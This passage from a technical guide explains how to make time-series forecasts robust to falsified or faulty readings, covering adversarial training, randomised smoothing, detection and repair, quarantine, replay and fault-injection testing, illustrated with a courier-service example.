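The original network had an average error of 7.6% on clean data. Training on scaled readings raised this to between 8.2% and 24.6%, depending on how many readings were scaled and by how much. Tang and colleagues kept only the settings that gave an error below 10% on clean data. The resulting models did better than the original when falsification was strong, but slightly worse when it was weak or absent. Training on one kind of falsification also helped against the other two kinds they tested, so it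 may help against accidental faults that nobody has anticipated.

Tang and colleagues suggest using the robust model only after an alarm. If its error on clean data is 9.8% and false alarms occur on 5% of days, the average error on clean data rises only from 7.6% to about 7.7%. However, the robust model then gives no protection against falsifications that the detector misses.

Adversarial training can also prepare a model for missing inputs. Xu and Teng (2023), in *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting*, let an attacker block any of six weather inputs, which the operator then replaces with zero or the average. There are only 64 combinations of blocked and available inputs, so the worst one can be found exactly. Their method took about 3 milliseconds per forecast. An operator who has the complete inputs could use this calculation to get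 a guaranteed limit on how far any combination of gaps would move that forecast.

Training on the worst combinations generally cut the deviations by more than half, but the error on clean test data rose from 6.1% to about 6.9%.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the input many times and averages the forecasts:

g(x) = average of f(x + e), where e is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ

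Engineers can apply randomized smoothing to a finished model without retraining it (*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, 2026).

The decision tree forecasts 310 orders if the previous day had at most 350, and 390 otherwise. If its forecasts are averaged over random noise added to the previous day's count, with a standard deviation of 30 orders, a change in that count from 349 to 351 raises the forecast by about two orders instead of 80. If the true count is 300 and the false one is 351, the false count changes the forecast by 37 orders instead of 80. But a false count of 400 still changes it by 72, and averaging raises the forecast from the true count of 300 from 310 to 314.

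Smoothing doesn't protect a linear model from a false reading, because the positive and negative noise it adds cancels out. If the model gives yesterday's count a weight of 0.6, a false excess of 100 orders still raises its forecast by 60.

*Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, published in 2022, adapted smoothing to forecasts that give a probability distribution instead of a single number. Its proofs use an earlier result that also gives a simple guarantee for single-number forecasts. Suppose a model's forecasts always lie between a lowest value L and a highest value H, and let p = (g(x) − L) / (H − L) be the smoothed forecast's position in that range. If the changes to the inputs have a total size of s, the square root of the sum of their squares, then the new position is at most

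Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + s/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The lower limit has a minus sign instead of the plus.

Suppose a model's forecasts range from 0 to 600 orders, its smoothed forecast is 300, and σ is 30. A falsification of three orders can raise the forecast to at most 324. The limit rises to 505 for a falsification of 30 orders and to almost 600 for 100 orders, which makes the guarantee practically useless. A larger σ would tighten the limit but make the forecast less accurate on ordinary days.

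For probability forecasts, the paper proves one bound for vanishingly small changes and another for changes of any size. Under the second bound, the forecast distribution shifts on average by at most a constant times the size of the change. The paper gives no numerical value for this constant, which depends on σ and on how widely the model's forecasts can vary.

The next table shows the paper's results for road traffic, with errors in the first forecast hour as a percentage of total traffic. An attacker who spread the falsification evenly over the 96 input hours would change each reading by about 6% in the second row and 10% in the third.

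| Input | Original model | Smoothed | Trained on noisy data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14.6% | 19.6% | 14.9% | 18.6% |
| Medium falsification | 46.7% | 41.2% | 35.9% | 35.6% |
| Large falsification | 56.1% | 48.9% | 54.8% | 52.0% |

Smoothing alone raised the error on clean data by a third and cut the error under the large falsification by an eighth. Training on noisy data barely raised the error on clean data and helped more against the medium falsification. On electricity data, it roughly halved the error at that level, while smoothing with less noise had almost no effect. Training on noisy data is therefore the better first step for most services, although it comes with no guarantee.

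*Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2022) extended smoothing to models that forecast several related series. It guarantees that, for d series, the probability that a forecast falls below any given level changes by at most √d × s/σ. Because a probability cannot change by more than 1, the guarantee is uninformative for ten series once s exceeds about a third of σ.

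In one set of tests, the attacker changed the forecast for one electricity customer by falsifying only other customers' readings. When the attacker could falsify the readings of all nine others, smoothing cut the forecast loss from 1.03 to 0.89, and a form of adversarial training cut it to 0.65. When the attacker falsified the readings of about one customer, chosen partly at random, both defences increased the loss, from 0.44 without a defence to 0.59 with smoothing and 0.49 with adversarial training. Engineers therefore need to test a defence against attacks that falsify a few customers' readings as well as attacks that falsify many.

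All these smoothing guarantees concern a forecast's stability, not its accuracy. The certificate in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026), for example, is centred on the smoothed model's own prediction, so it can be calculated when the forecast is due, before the true outcome is known. A forecast that is already 50 orders too high can therefore still have a good certificate.

Smoothing guarantees also cover changes added to the input values, as *Position* (2025) notes for classifiers. A duplicate batch or a badly filled gap is such a change, but it is often far larger than any useful guarantee covers.

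### Deep state-space forecasters

A state-space model keeps an internal summary of a series, updates it with each reading and forecasts from it. A deep state-space model stacks several of these with neural-network layers. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, Anand and Pappas (2026) applied adversarial training to one such model, Spacetime. The attacker in their study can change the input by any amount that does not set off the detector.

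A simplified version of Spacetime without nonlinear layers has a proven, exact limit on how much false inputs can change its forecasts. Its forecasts are a matrix H multiplied by the inputs, so a falsification of total size s can change them by at most s times H's largest singular value. For the courier service's formula, which gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4 to two past counts, that value is √(0.6² + 0.4²), or about 0.72. A falsification of total size 100 can therefore change the next day's forecast by at most about 72 orders. The limit does not apply to the full Spacetime model.

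The simplified version also helps explain why some models amplify errors. If a model feeds its forecasts back as inputs and each step multiplies an error by 0.9, an error of 10 shrinks to 2.8 after 12 steps. If each step multiplies it by 1.05, the same error grows to 18. Engineers can calculate these factors for the linear parts of a model before using it.

When the readings were clean, adversarial training lowered the average forecast error on one customer's electricity data from 48 kilowatts to 46. Anand and Pappas think the extra training reduced overfitting. They do not report the original model's error under attack on this data set, so the protective effect there is unknown.

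Anand and Pappas also compared two detectors, each with a model trained against it. The first is a neural network that tries to reconstruct the input, and the second, which is simpler, measures the size of the forecast error. They prefer the first because each unit of falsification caused less forecast error. But the attacker could make much larger changes without setting it off, so the average error under attack was 225 kilowatts, compared with 108 for the simpler detector. The simpler detector also gave fewer false alarms, two or three a year instead of four or five a month. An operator would have good reason to choose it, although the test covered only 50 moments in the year.

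The results on three other data sets were modest. For San Francisco road traffic, adversarial training cut the error under attack by 5% but raised the error on clean data by 6%. For river flow, the error under attack fell from 12.1 to 10.1, and the error on clean data fell from 10.6 to 7.4. The training made the river-flow model more accurate overall but not more resistant to the attack, which added 1.5 to the error before training and 2.7 after.

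### Detecting, repairing and auditing

Shi and colleagues combined several defences in one system for electricity forecasts. When its detector rejects a record of 256 hourly readings, the system tries to repair the record so that the forecasting model still has current data.

To repair a rejected record, the system first searches up to 10,000 clean records from the same customer for the most similar one. It then uses a wavelet transform to separate the rejected record into a slow trend and four levels of faster detail, and shrinks the detail at each level by the amount that brings the result closest to the clean record. It does not substitute the clean record, because that would replace current conditions with old ones. If the most similar record is too different, the system makes no repair and uses a persistence forecast, which carries a past value forward.

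The table compares this method with simpler ones. A repair counts as harmful if it increases the forecast error by more than 1%.

| Repair method | Reduction in input error | Harmful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Savitzky–Golay filter, which fits short curves to the data | 31.6% | 12.7% |
| Kalman smoother | 35.8% | 10.8% |
| Wavelets with fixed shrinkage | 42.6% | 8.1% |
| Wavelets with shrinkage fitted to each record | 63.4% | 5.4% |
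| The same, with no repair if the clean record is too different | 61.8% | 2.1% |

Rejecting doubtful repairs lost little of the benefit and avoided more than half of the harm. However, the repaired records were still far from the true ones. On Shi and colleagues' measure, a flat line at the record's true average has an error of 1, while the repaired records had errors of at least 1.6 in all six combinations of data set and attack.

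Repair improved the forecasts more than the inputs. It brought the TimeLLM model's forecasts 39% to 89% closer to those from clean data, and TimesFM's 9% to 45% closer. Repair worked worst during rare events, when the input error fell by only 29% and nearly 10% of repairs did harm. The system also often finds no close match during these events, so the quality of the persistence forecast matters most then.

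Detection and repair took 8 milliseconds on average and 14.5 at worst. An industry standard allows 16 milliseconds for certain control messages, including transmission, so the slowest case leaves only 1.5 milliseconds to send the message.

In a separate part of the system, an AI agent, Claude Code, reads the logs of grid devices and reports suspected attacks. The system discards any report whose cited log lines do not match the real log, and a person decides what to do about the rest. In a simulated grid, the agent found 14 of 18 attacks and gave five false alerts in 180 normal periods. A set of fixed rules found 11 and gave eight false alerts. When a quarter of the log was missing, the agent's detection rate fell from 78% to 67%.

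Shi and colleagues tested the forecasting defences and the audit agent on different data, and did not measure the damage from decisions based on a wrong forecast. The two attacks in the forecasting tests were not designed to evade the detector, so an attacker who adapts to it might do better.

### Acting on a doubtful forecast

When the readings are in doubt, a forecast should have a wider range. Suppose the courier service records 400 orders on a Tuesday instead of the usual 300. With the weights above, Wednesday's forecast is 360 if the count is true and 300 if it is false. A range based only on the model's past errors would move up to 360 without widening. A range that covers both cases would show the manager that the forecast depends on one doubtful count.

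The manager can then compare the cost of an extra shift with the expected loss from going without one. Suppose the shift costs $400, and going without it during a real surge loses $600 in orders. If the chance that the count is false is 9%, the expected loss is 0.91 × $600, or $546, so the shift is worth its cost. If the number of idle couriers has not fallen and the chance has risen to 47%, the expected loss is $318, which is less than the cost of the shift, so the manager should not add it.

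The same calculation shows when a person should check the data. If the payment records could show whether the surge was real, the manager would pay for the shift only when it was. With a 47% chance of a false count, the expected cost would fall from $318 to 0.53 × $400, or $212, so the check is worth up to $106. With a 9% chance, it is worth only $36. Human review is most useful when a decision is expensive and the data are in serious doubt. It also needs a default action in case nobody answers in time.

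The system can also fall back on a forecast made from trusted data. In the Google Maps tests, using historical speeds alone gave an error 30% higher than the full model's for trips starting immediately, and 11% higher for trips starting an hour later. This increase in error is acceptable for a short period, but a forecast based on historical speeds would miss a new jam. An attacker could also send obviously false readings to trigger the fallback and keep live data out of the forecast. A fallback that repeats the last reading must use one from before the suspected fault, or it will repeat the error.

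The service can also limit how quickly its actions respond to a changed forecast. Suppose a delivery app updates its estimate every five minutes and can change it by at most five minutes each time. If a false jam adds 18 minutes to the forecast for two updates, the displayed estimate is too long by 5, 10 and then 5 minutes, instead of by 18 minutes twice. But if a real jam adds 18 minutes, the estimate is too short by 13, 8 and then 3 minutes before it catches up.

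The limits can differ by direction. In the power system that Chen, Tan and Zhang simulated, forecasts that were too low did more harm than ones that were too high, so an operator of that system could let planned generation rise quickly but fall slowly. A speed limit alone cannot stop gradual falsification, because an error that grows by one minute per update reaches 18 minutes in an hour and a half. The service also needs a cap on how far the estimate may move from a trusted baseline without a check.

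### Quarantine and replay

Quarantine means storing suspect readings separately, so that neither live forecasts nor retraining use them until someone checks them. The service also has to quarantine every feature it calculated from those readings. Otherwise a weekly average could still include a false count that was kept out of the order table.

Damage is easier to limit when there are records of what happened to each reading. Shi and colleagues give every input record an identifier and store a hash, a short code calculated from the received values, so that any later change to those values can be detected. The same identifier appears in the records of the detector's decision, the repair, the forecast and any action by the operator, so staff can find every forecast and decision that involved a suspect input record.

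If a false reading has already changed the model, the service can restore an earlier version and replay the corrected data. Suppose a continuously updated estimate gives each new count a weight of 10%. The estimate is 300 orders on Monday, and false counts of 400 on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday raise it to 327. Even if every later count is correct, the estimate is still 13 orders too high a week later. Restoring Monday's estimate and replaying the three days with the true counts of 300 removes the error immediately.

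To do this, the service needs the original readings, regular copies of the model and its features, and the software version in use at the time. It also needs the time the false counts began. If they really started the previous Friday, Monday's copy is already wrong, and if the counts were falsified gradually, there may be no obvious start. Replay also cannot recover orders lost because the false forecast left too few couriers on duty and customers never placed them.

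### Testing with known artifacts

Engineers can test these measures by adding known artifacts to a copy of the system. The copy should have its own database and no connection to customers, couriers or live routing.

The TS-Fault benchmark is a useful template for designing the test. Zhao and colleagues define each fault by easily understood settings, such as its start, duration, size and the series it affects. They run every forecast with and without the fault, so any difference comes from the fault. They place faults near events such as trend changes or daily peaks, because many randomly placed faults would hit readings that hardly matter and make the system look safer than it is.

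TS-Fault tests only forecasting models. A delivery service should test the whole chain, from the first validation rule to the staffing decision, and record at least four results.

| Result | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Forecast shift | Forecast with the artifact minus forecast without it |
| Time to detection | Time from the first false reading to the first alarm it causes |
| False alarms | Alarms per week in the run without the artifact |
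| Decision cost | Cost of the decisions with the artifact minus the cost without it, both calculated with the true demand |

The artifacts should vary in size, because the largest are not always the most harmful. Suppose the service rejects daily counts above 348 and uses a fallback instead. On a day with 300 real orders, 100 false orders trigger the rule, and the fallback removes most of the error. But 48 false orders pass the check and add 29 orders to the next day's forecast.

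Because staffing depends on a threshold, the same artifact can leave staffing unchanged on one day and add a shift on another, so testing on a single day is not enough. Engineers should calculate the average and the worst result over several months of data, and keep some fault settings secret from the people who tune the defences.

The tests should include real storms, holidays and traffic jams with no false data, to catch a system that passes the false-data tests only because it never reacts to new readings. If the service records how long each defence delays the response to a real event, it can compare that delay with the damage the defence prevents.

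Engineers can test recovery in the same copy. They leave an artifact in place for three days, restore an earlier version, replay the correct data and compare the forecasts with those from a run that never contained the artifact. If the forecasts differ, a false value may remain somewhere the replay did not update, such as a stored average.
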